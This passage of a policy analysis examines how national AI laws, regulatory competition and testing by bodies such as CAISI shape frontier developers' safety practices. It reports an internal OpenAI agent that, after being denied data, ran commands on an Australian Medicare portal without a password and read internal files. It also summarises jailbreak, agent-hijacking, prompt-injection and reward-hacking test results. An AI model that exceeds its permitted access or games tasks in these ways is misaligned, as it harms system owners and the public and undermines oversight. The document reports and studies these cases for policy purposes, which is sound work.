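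Some models also fall below the laws' compute thresholds. R1 was built on an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, which used 37 billion parameters for each token (roughly a word fragment) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The EU could have designated such a model anyway, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have applied to it.

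### Models that developers keep to themselves

A government cannot use a sales ban to control a model that its developer does not sell. OpenAI had not released one of its two models involved in the Hugging Face attack. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, maintains that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle. That reading is reasonable for a model that the developer intends to sell in Europe, since the developer must presumably manage it carefully from the start, but it is less convincing for a model that stays inside a laboratory in San Francisco.

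SB 53 deals with internal use more directly, requiring a large developer's framework to cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. California can enforce these requirements against OpenAI and Anthropic through local courts and subpoenas. A government with jurisdiction only over a developer's customers would struggle to check whether such a report was true.

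Where a developer is based therefore matters most for the models it never sells. These may also be the most dangerous, since developers usually test their newest systems internally first, sometimes without the safeguards they add for the public.

### What Australia could do about the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent got the server to run its commands without a password, read internal files and settings, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and Australia's Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively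 minor".

Australia did not know about the breach for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, when it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email the next day, and nine days passed before the Prime Minister's office heard. Australia was therefore at fault for part of the delay, as well as for failing to detect the intrusion.

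Once Australian officials knew about the hack, they could do a lot to their own systems. They confirmed and fixed the vulnerability, began a forensic investigation and set up a taskforce. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Australia also had a strong legal claim because the server was on its territory. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that Albanese warned of legal consequences.

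OpenAI, which is based in the United States, owned the agent and its logs and employed the people who ran it. Australian police could not search its offices or seize its records, and no Australian regulator could order it to stop running such agents in California. They could ask US authorities for help or rely on what OpenAI chose to share. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but an investigator would still want to check that evidence against the company's own records.

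American authorities could do more. Within about a week of Albanese's announcement, Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI over its models' cybersecurity incidents. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI developers, and attorneys general from 15 states were seeking information about the Hugging Face attack, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Australians may benefit if Bonta's lawsuit forces OpenAI to contain its agents better, but they have no say in its outcome.

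Australia's government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. The law could require developers, as a condition of selling in the country, to report any intrusion into Australian systems within a few days, including intrusions by unreleased models. OpenAI would probably comply, since prompt reporting is a small burden compared with losing a national market. Australia would find it much harder to enforce a rule about how developers contain their internal agents, because inspectors would need access to systems in the United States. Such a rule could also strain relations with the US government. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that Australia's earlier rules for technology companies, including a ban on social media for children under 16, had already drawn criticism from Washington.

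## Whether competition between governments weakens safety rules

Australia's government will draft its AI law knowing that developers can keep products out of a market they find too strict. A government that hosts developers, or hopes to, also worries that a strict law might send them abroad, along with the jobs and tax revenue they bring. If every host loosens its rules for that reason, each can end up with weaker rules than it would choose if the others did not loosen theirs. Economists call this a race to the bottom. The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that AI may be heading for one, but offers no data.

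### The argument over Delaware

The debate began with company law. Most large listed American companies are incorporated in Delaware. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that Delaware had attracted them by favouring managers over shareholders. Managers choose where a company incorporates, but shareholders lose money if the law lets managers enrich themselves. Other states then copied Delaware to keep their own companies from leaving. Cary wanted Congress to set minimum standards for every state.

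The law professor Ralph Winter replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that Cary had overlooked investors. They pay less for shares in a company whose managers can cheat them, which makes it harder for the company to raise money and easier for someone to take it over. Managers therefore have a reason to incorporate in a state that protects shareholders, which encourages states that want their business to offer that protection.

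The evidence since then doesn't strongly support either side. Robert Daines, in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), compared thousands of listed companies between 1981 and 1996 and found that those incorporated in Delaware were worth more than similar companies elsewhere. But Guhan Subramanian's *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) found this premium only among small companies, and only until 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98% of the sample by size, showed no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002.

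Winter's reply works only if the people whom a bad law would hurt can make the company pay for it. Some customers of AI developers can do this. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI system to firms that bear costs when the system is unsafe. Those firms will pay more for a safer system, so the developer invests in safety even without a law requiring it, and generally invests more when the firms compete with one another. By the same reasoning, a bank might prefer to buy from a developer whose government checks its AI systems properly.

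A hospital that criminals attack with an AI model has no such influence, because it never bought anything from the developer. Most victims of a catastrophe would be in the same position. Cary's worry therefore fits frontier AI safety better than company law, where the people at risk were at least shareholders.

### A model with two countries

A small model with invented numbers illustrates when a country would gain from loosening its rules. Two countries each host one developer under strict rules. Hosting a developer is worth R to a country. Each developer under lax rules adds harm D worldwide, and each country bears a share a of that harm. If one country loosens its rules, the other country's developer moves there with probability m.

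The country that loosens gains mR on average. But its own developer now works under lax rules, which costs it aD, and the second developer may do so too, which costs it another maD on average. Loosening pays when:

mR > aD(1 + m)

If R = 10, D = 20 and a = 0.1, this becomes 10m > 2(1 + m), which is true when m is above 0.25. With the same R and D, if the second developer is certain to move (m = 1), loosening the rules leaves the country better off only when it bears less than a quarter of the harm.

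Suppose m is 0.5. The first country gains 5 and bears 3 in extra harm, for a net gain of 2, although worldwide harm rises by 30. The second country can keep its developer by loosening its rules as well. This saves it 5 on average and adds only 1 to the harm it bears, since its developer might have ended up under lax rules anyway. Both countries then keep their developers, but each bears 4 more in harm than if neither had loosened its rules.

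A government also has more reason to loosen its rules once another has done so. It then gains by following if mR is greater than aD(1 − m), which with these numbers requires m to be above only about 0.17. If m were 0.2, neither government would start a race, but if one loosened its rules for an unrelated reason, such as an election, the other would follow.

A market-access rule makes moving to a country with lax rules less attractive, because a developer that must pass the same tests to sell in a large market saves less by moving. If such a rule reduces m from 0.4 to 0.2, a government that would have gained from loosening its safety rules no longer does. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) proposes that countries where people use AI cooperate on market-access rules, which would enlarge the market that a developer would lose by ignoring them.

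However, the rule also reduces D, because a developer in the lax country still has to run the tests. If D falls from 20 to 10, a country that loosens once again gains more (2) than it loses (1.2). The rule still helps, because the worldwide harm from one country's loosening falls from 28 to 12, but it may not stop governments from loosening. The rule would reduce D much less for models that developers never sell.

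Most importantly, the model omits the value of arriving first. A government may want a leading developer mainly because it expects the first country with very powerful AI to gain a lasting advantage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews several models of such races. Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms share a risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance. They can race forever only if the risk is low. If governments behave similarly, whether they keep racing depends largely on how dangerous their officials believe AI to be.

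The model also assumes that a government knows m, but in practice governments learn about m mostly from developers, who benefit if officials overestimate it. The model also ignores how governments feel about losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who had fallen behind in a simulated race were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and that players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The players weren't ministers, but a government that thinks it is losing may well accept risks it would refuse if it were ahead.

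### How companies and governments respond to each other

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this competition as a three-step game. A government first decides whether to regulate activity on its own territory. If it does, a company can comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity to a laxer country while still selling to customers in the first one. If the company evades the rule, the government then either tolerates this or extends its law to conduct abroad.

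Google Books is cited as an example of successful evasion. European copyright law did not apply to Google's scanning of the books because it took place in the United States, where courts accepted it as fair use. Europeans could then search the results online. Governments can respond by changing the law. After a court ruled in Microsoft's dispute with the FBI that the company did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American companies to produce data wherever they keep it.

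Lancieri and his co-authors think evasion is relatively rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond this way. Within one country, the outcome is therefore no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or withdrawal, as when Google and Meta left China.

When governments compete for companies, a company can reward a lenient host with jobs and exports, which gives that host a reason to become even more lenient. The article's example is Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, while Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives. The article does not measure how much of Ireland's policy resulted from competitive pressure. It describes four possible outcomes for the world.

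| Outcome | When it is likely | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate national rules | Companies can adapt products cheaply, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection |
| Agreed common rules | Differences are costly, and governments are willing to bridge them | Merger control |
| One government's rules spread | A single worldwide product is cheapest, and other governments do not object | Apple's switch to USB-C chargers |
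| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Content moderation |

For AI, they predict mostly fragmented regulation, with bursts of cooperation between countries that share interests. They think governments have too much at stake to accept foreign rules, even if refusing them means worse AI models at home.

The prediction that national rules would fragment has been fairly accurate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* describes national rules as incompatible by 2025. But the frontier AI laws that CSIS compared have much in common. Fragmentation is also quite different from a race to the bottom, because some countries' rules can be very strict.

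### What happened to ships, factories and profits

Older industries provide more evidence about Cary's fear than AI does. Shipowners can register a vessel in a country to which they have no other connection, for little more than a fee and some paperwork. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage. *Flag States and Safety* (Alderton and Winchester, 2002) compared casualty rates by country of registration for 1997 to 1999. Open registries, which accept foreign owners, had higher rates on average, although the rates varied widely from one open registry to another.

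Ports limited the damage by inspecting foreign ships. European maritime authorities have coordinated these inspections since 1982, and they can detain unsafe ships whatever flag they fly. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, in *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections* (2008), studied Swedish inspections between 1996 and 2001 and estimated that ships had roughly 60% fewer deficiencies at their next inspection. Detention is expensive for owners, so a registry with a bad record becomes less attractive. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have spent years on the European authorities' list of the best-performing flags. Port inspection is in effect a market-access rule, with the advantage that inspectors can examine the ship in person.

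Factories are harder to move, but regulation still affects where they go. Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002) found that between 1972 and 1987, American counties that came under stricter air-pollution rules lost about 590,000 jobs relative to counties that did not, though some of those jobs moved to another county. Levinson and Taylor's *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008) examined US trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries from 1977 to 1986 and found that net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most.

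Despite this, the US government tightened its air pollution rules. Shapiro and Walker found in *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?* (2018) that manufacturers' air pollution fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008 while their output grew. They attributed most of the fall to stricter regulation, and much less to production moving abroad. But smoke mainly harms people who live near the factory and can vote against the government that allowed it, so a is high in the model.

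Carbon dioxide is a closer comparison, because its harm is spread across the world. When the EU made industry pay for its emissions, it gave free permits to sectors it thought might otherwise leave. Martin, Muûls and colleagues drew on interviews with managers at 761 manufacturing firms in six European countries for *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk* (2014). They concluded that the EU had given many firms far more free permits than were needed to keep them. The EU has since begun to replace free permits with a charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports, wherever the producer is based.

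Corporate tax is the clearest example of a race to the bottom between governments. The average statutory rate across the more than 100 countries and territories in the OECD's figures fell from about 28% in 2000 to about 21% in 2023. *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) studied 21 rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s and found that governments cut their rates in response to cuts elsewhere. Companies can also move profits on paper without moving any staff. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2023) compared the profits of foreign and local firms in tax havens and estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of their foreign profits to havens in 2015. More than 130 governments agreed on a 15% minimum rate in 2021, but in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American groups from the deal's main provisions.

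A frontier developer today most resembles a steelworks subject to a carbon price. Both are difficult to move, and most of the harm they might cause would fall outside the host country. If the comparison holds, few existing developers will leave because of safety rules, some new investment will go elsewhere, and governments will concede more than they need to. AI would become more like shipping if developers could change host countries as cheaply as shipowners can register their ships in another country.

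### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

Worries about competition influenced the debate. Lancieri and his co-authors recount that a 2024 expert report for the President of the European Commission called the Act too complex and restrictive, and recommended reform to protect Europe's position in the "global AI competition". In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) warned that this turn toward deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and the EU's credibility as a standard-setter.

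The rules were also delayed for a practical reason, which was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late. According to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, the draft standard on quality management reached public consultation only in October 2025, ten months before the duties were set to apply. A government with no fear of foreign competition might therefore have postponed the rules too.

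Fear of losing developers is the weakest explanation for the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties. Those duties apply to companies that offer high-risk systems in the EU, wherever they are based, so the delay helps an American company as much as a French one and gives neither a reason to move. The EU also kept its duties for general-purpose models, which matter far more to frontier developers than the high-risk duties do.

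More probably, European governments were afraid of having fewer AI products and slower businesses. The FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, but AI Is Everywhere* (2026), an opinion article critical of the Act, acknowledges that the think tank Bruegel disputes that digital regulation is to blame for Europe's position, because European research and development had been declining for decades. But companies sometimes stay away. The FII Institute reports that OpenEvidence, an American medical AI company, withdrew from the EU and Britain, citing regulatory risk.

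In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large models on which other products are built. This is the clearest European case of host governments trying to protect their developers. France was home to Mistral and Germany to Aleph Alpha, which both developed such models. The final Act still included binding rules for them.

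### The US government against the states

Whereas Cary wanted federal law to stop states from lowering their standards, the Trump administration wants it to prevent stricter state rules on AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but Congress later dropped it. As CSIS recounts, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then proposed limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules. An executive order in December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override them. None of these efforts had displaced California's law by early December 2026.

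Officials talk more about losing to China than about developers leaving the country. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to win was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) likewise attributes the change in federal policy mainly to the race with China. The two-country model leaves out the value of being first in that race. Fear that developers will leave is a poor explanation for the change, since the federal government could probably stop them.

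Google asked the federal government in March 2025 to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI complained that a patchwork of rules would slow innovation. A single national law can save developers money even if it is fairly strict, so these requests don't prove that the companies want a lax one. But a light federal law that replaced the state laws without adding new requirements would weaken the rules overall.

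In a summary of their work, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold interpret an earlier order, from January 2025, as a possible invitation for companies to move to the United States. Most frontier developers outside China were already there, so there were few left for it to attract.

The administration has also moved towards more oversight. After Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities in the spring of 2026, officials considered requiring a government review before release. In June they settled for letting developers choose whether to give the government access to unreleased models. The Commerce Department also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

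The states that passed frontier AI laws are a better test of whether governments fear losing firms. California has the most developers, and they could move to another state far more easily than abroad. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Lancieri and his co-authors attribute the veto partly to technology companies' warnings about the innovation race. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which left out the shutdown requirement. Fear of losing companies may have weakened California's law, but did not stop the state from passing one.

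Illinois kept the third-party evaluation requirement that California and New York dropped, as the model predicts for a state with no frontier developer to lose. No frontier developer is headquartered in Michigan either, and the state's pending bill contains the same requirement.

But these are only a few states, and there are other explanations. Illinois acted later, after Mythos had made the dangers more obvious and companies had accepted the lighter laws in California and New York. Also, a developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would still be covered by these laws.

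### Whether safety rules cost a country its lead

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against the idea that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if the country can turn extra speed into a lasting lead, the rules slow development significantly, and arriving first brings more security than the country loses by dropping safeguards.

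Abiri cites Stanford's figures on how quickly China caught up as evidence against a lasting American lead. In January 2024 the best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. By February 2025 its lead was 1.7%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. These figures are nearly two years old, and the MMLU gap probably shrank partly because top models were approaching the maximum score. But they show that a large American advantage in chips and investment had not kept China far behind. Even so, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI systems started to do most AI research.

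Companies' most common claim is that rules slow development. Abiri reports that OpenAI warned the US government of "regulatory arbitrage" that would send development to countries with little oversight. But several of the relocation warnings he collects have little to do with safety law. During a consultation on copyright, OpenAI told the British government that investment and talent would go to more welcoming countries. Anthropic's warning that American developers might have to relocate overseas was about energy. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British start-up group, 43% of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, and the group's evidence emphasised shortages of capital and talent.

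China complicates the claim that strict rules make a country fall behind in AI. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for public generative AI services, and Baidu's Ernie Bot reportedly waited about six months for approval. Officials removed a general licensing requirement from the draft rules, apparently to help Chinese industry, but they kept the assessments and the political controls on content.

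Abiri goes further and argues, on weaker evidence, that good regulation speeds up innovation. Companies that completed a British programme for testing financial products under supervision received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the programme probably attracted and selected promising companies. The median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began with a 1992 law making drug companies pay fees towards the reviews. That is a good argument for giving regulators enough staff, which the EU's AI Office lacks. Abiri also concedes that the Dodd-Frank banking law raised costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. A review he cites, by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, finds that environmental rules generally have only small effects on competitiveness.

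Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of American safety laws. He puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test frontier models, at about $5 million and $15 million. He assumes that a company would need $25 million to do similar work and that a next-generation model would cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to around 1%. Alexander adds another 1% for outside audits and tracking the location of chips. With this 2% increase, if the United States could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

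These are rough guesses, but the conclusion about laws like SB 53 would hold even if the estimate were several times too low. Chip exports would matter much more. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage in new compute from between 10 and 30 times to about twice. The administration opposes state safety laws because of the race with China, yet it has loosened its own limits on these sales.

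Abiri's security argument is that a country which races ahead without safeguards will soon face rivals with the same dangerous abilities, because leads are short. He expects the damage to come first from cyberattacks and misinformation, later from easier access to biological weapons, and eventually from systems that nobody can control. This is a good reason for a leading country to keep its own developers careful and their model weights secure. It is a weaker answer to an official who worries that a rival will build something dangerous anyway, since American rules cannot make a Chinese developer careful.

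Neither Abiri nor Alexander shows that a much more burdensome rule would do developers little harm. If a country made every frontier model wait six months for approval before its developer could use it, even internally, the developer could fall well behind foreign rivals. The country's government would have a much better reason to fear strict rules, and would probably want other governments to adopt the same waiting period first.

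## Whether developers in different countries differ in safety practice

Competition between governments affects safety only if their rules change what developers do. The best evidence that rules have this effect would be a single developer that treated two governments differently, or changed its practice when a new law took effect. Weaker evidence would be that companies under one government behaved alike, and differently from similar companies elsewhere. A difference in safety practice between the average American developer and the average Chinese one would not prove that rules were the cause, because the companies also differ in wealth, in the capability of their models and in whether they publish their weights.

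### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades five American developers, three Chinese ones and France's Mistral. (Google DeepMind, based in London, counts as American here because Google owns it.) The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, lets outsiders test them before release and protects whistleblowers. It used company documents, research, news reports and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered.

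Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average across the areas on the American scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0. The table shows the overall score and the grades in four of the areas.

| Developer | Home country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
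|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | D |
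| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | D- |

The American developers average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one grade. But the American scores span two full grades, and two of the three Chinese developers score higher than xAI. The gap comes almost entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because Meta and xAI average 0.99, not far above the Chinese companies.

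Country may still be related to the scores. Of the 56 ways to pick three companies from the eight American and Chinese ones, only three give an average as low as the Chinese group's. A gap this large would therefore be fairly unlikely to arise by chance, but this calculation cannot show whether the cause is the Chinese government or something else that Chinese developers share, such as having less money.

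Companies under the same government also moved in opposite directions. Between the index's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The ranking depends on what the experts were grading. Every American developer scored higher than every non-American one on safety frameworks, which are published documents. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than both Meta and xAI on current harms, where grades rely more on tests of how models behave. The information-sharing grades partly reflect whether a company reports to a G7 process on AI or has signed the EU's code of practice. A Chinese company has less reason to do either, since China is not in the G7.

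The institute tried to correct for such differences by giving the experts a summary of Chinese regulation. It concluded that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected that regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. If so, being regulated in China raised their grades, though not equally. DeepSeek is subject to the same national rules as Z.ai but scored about half as high.

Mistral came last despite being based in the EU, which has the most demanding AI law. The Future of Life Institute calls this "European dissonance". Mistral's result is weak evidence against the law, because Mistral is one company and the EU could not enforce the law's duties for general-purpose models until two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

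The Future of Life Institute is not neutral, since it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States in February 2026. Several of the graders are also well known for their concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This probably lowers every developer's grades, but it gives the graders no obvious reason to favour one country.

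Mistral objected that the index penalises developers who publish their weights, because their customers decide which safeguards to add. This objection is reasonable for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral scored below Z.ai and DeepSeek, which also publish their weights.

### American government tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents running on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow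 malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

CAISI has a political interest in such results. President Trump directed it in his AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". Political pressure could influence which tests CAISI chooses and how it describes them, but it is very unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 8% and 94%.

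The next detailed comparison was less one-sided. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Z.ai had released in June. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Public methods of hijacking AI agents never worked on it, but attacks that CAISI tailored to each model succeeded more easily against GLM-5.2 than against the American models. It never refused the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models but fewer than other Chinese models.

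In these safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models through online services, with the filters that their developers add. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai applies on its own service. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* describes the same use of downloaded weights in the DeepSeek test. The results are a fair measure of what a criminal could get from a Chinese model, since a criminal can also download it and even remove the refusals that remain, but they don't reliably show how carefully Z.ai runs its own service.

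CAISI also took all its American models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers on the AI Safety Index. Comparing the Chinese models with xAI's might have given quite different results.

Still, the American models included Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about as good at hacking as GLM-5.2, so Z.ai being behind probably doesn't fully explain GLM-5.2's weaker biology safeguards.

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, so American bias is less of a worry. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But the testers had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so the test cannot show which country's safeguards work better. The best American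 models were more dangerous in this test. They got past step 28 of a simulated 32-step attack, while Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average.

### A wider comparison of American models

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes more American developers. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits a loophole to score well on a task without doing it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were models from Nvidia, another American company.

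Gray Swan also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The most and least resistant models both came from California companies. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot all publish their models' weights, and Gray Swan found that such models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Openness therefore seems to explain these results better than country does. One test is also not enough to judge a whole company, since Google had the model that best resisted prompt injection and one that did very poorly on reward hacking. Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself, but it developed new benchmarks with Nvidia and benefits commercially when people worry about AI safety. Neither fact gives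 it a clear reason to favour American models over Chinese ones.

### Practice and disclosure in China

The clearest difference between Chinese and American developers is whether they publish safety frameworks. By June 2026, all five American developers in the AI Safety Index had published one, while none of the three Chinese developers had. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank with government funding, writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese developers also withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies.

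A company can take precautions without publishing them. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute credits it with some meaningful preparation for incidents and for threats from models it uses internally. Z.ai also delayed its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks for extra safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

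The testing did not produce strong safeguards. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks and completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. Anthropic reported that fairly simple techniques got around the model's safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its report deserves some caution, but Irregular's finding is consistent with it.

China's government has more influence over what developers disclose. Under rules from 2025, developers must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had identified, which it said included only those already known. It later took the list down and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Colville sees this as a sign that developers can share such information only as far as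 the government allows. Reporting vulnerabilities through the state may keep them from criminals for longer, but outsiders lose a way of checking what the model can do.

The Chinese government's influence on developers is clearest in political censorship. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. China's content rules are the obvious explanation. Developers there evidently change their models when the government insists, so their safeguards against hacking may be weak partly because officials have not insisted on stronger ones.

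### Rules in twenty middle powers

Most governments outside the United States and China have asked for even less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other middle powers, meaning places that influence how people use AI but host no frontier developer. France and Canada count because Mistral, in France, and Cohere, in Canada, appear to train their models with less compute than California's threshold for a frontier model.

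The researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and proposals, and coded each relevant provision under four headings: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where they had confirmed that a jurisdiction had no such provision.

The 20 jurisdictions mostly cover the same subjects, but to different extents. Sixteen have provisions under at least three of the four headings, and 11 have provisions under all four. Only five have more than one provision under every heading, and only 22% of all provisions are in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost all public bodies that evaluate models lack the power to act on their findings.

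The prohibitions have a similar weakness. They cover how people use AI systems nearly four times as often as what the systems can do, so the authorities usually have to wait for misuse before acting.

The mapping is a draft by AI governance researchers, and local experts helped check its findings. It describes rules and does not measure whether any of them has made a developer more careful, but it helps explain why so little evidence of that kind exists. Researchers cannot measure the effect of a binding duty to test models when only the EU has one and it is still new.

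### The same developer and two governments

Anthropic's dealings with Britain and the United States in 2026 come closer to a proper test, because one developer dealt with two governments. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to give its latest model to the British institute for testing. In June, the company had promised the US government expanded early access to its models as part of the settlement that ended the export controls.

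Britain had no law requiring Anthropic to hand over the model, and could not switch off its products worldwide, as the United States had just done. On its face, this suggests that a developer shares most with the government that can hurt it most, which would be a real effect of location. Ruberry describes fears in the UK that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

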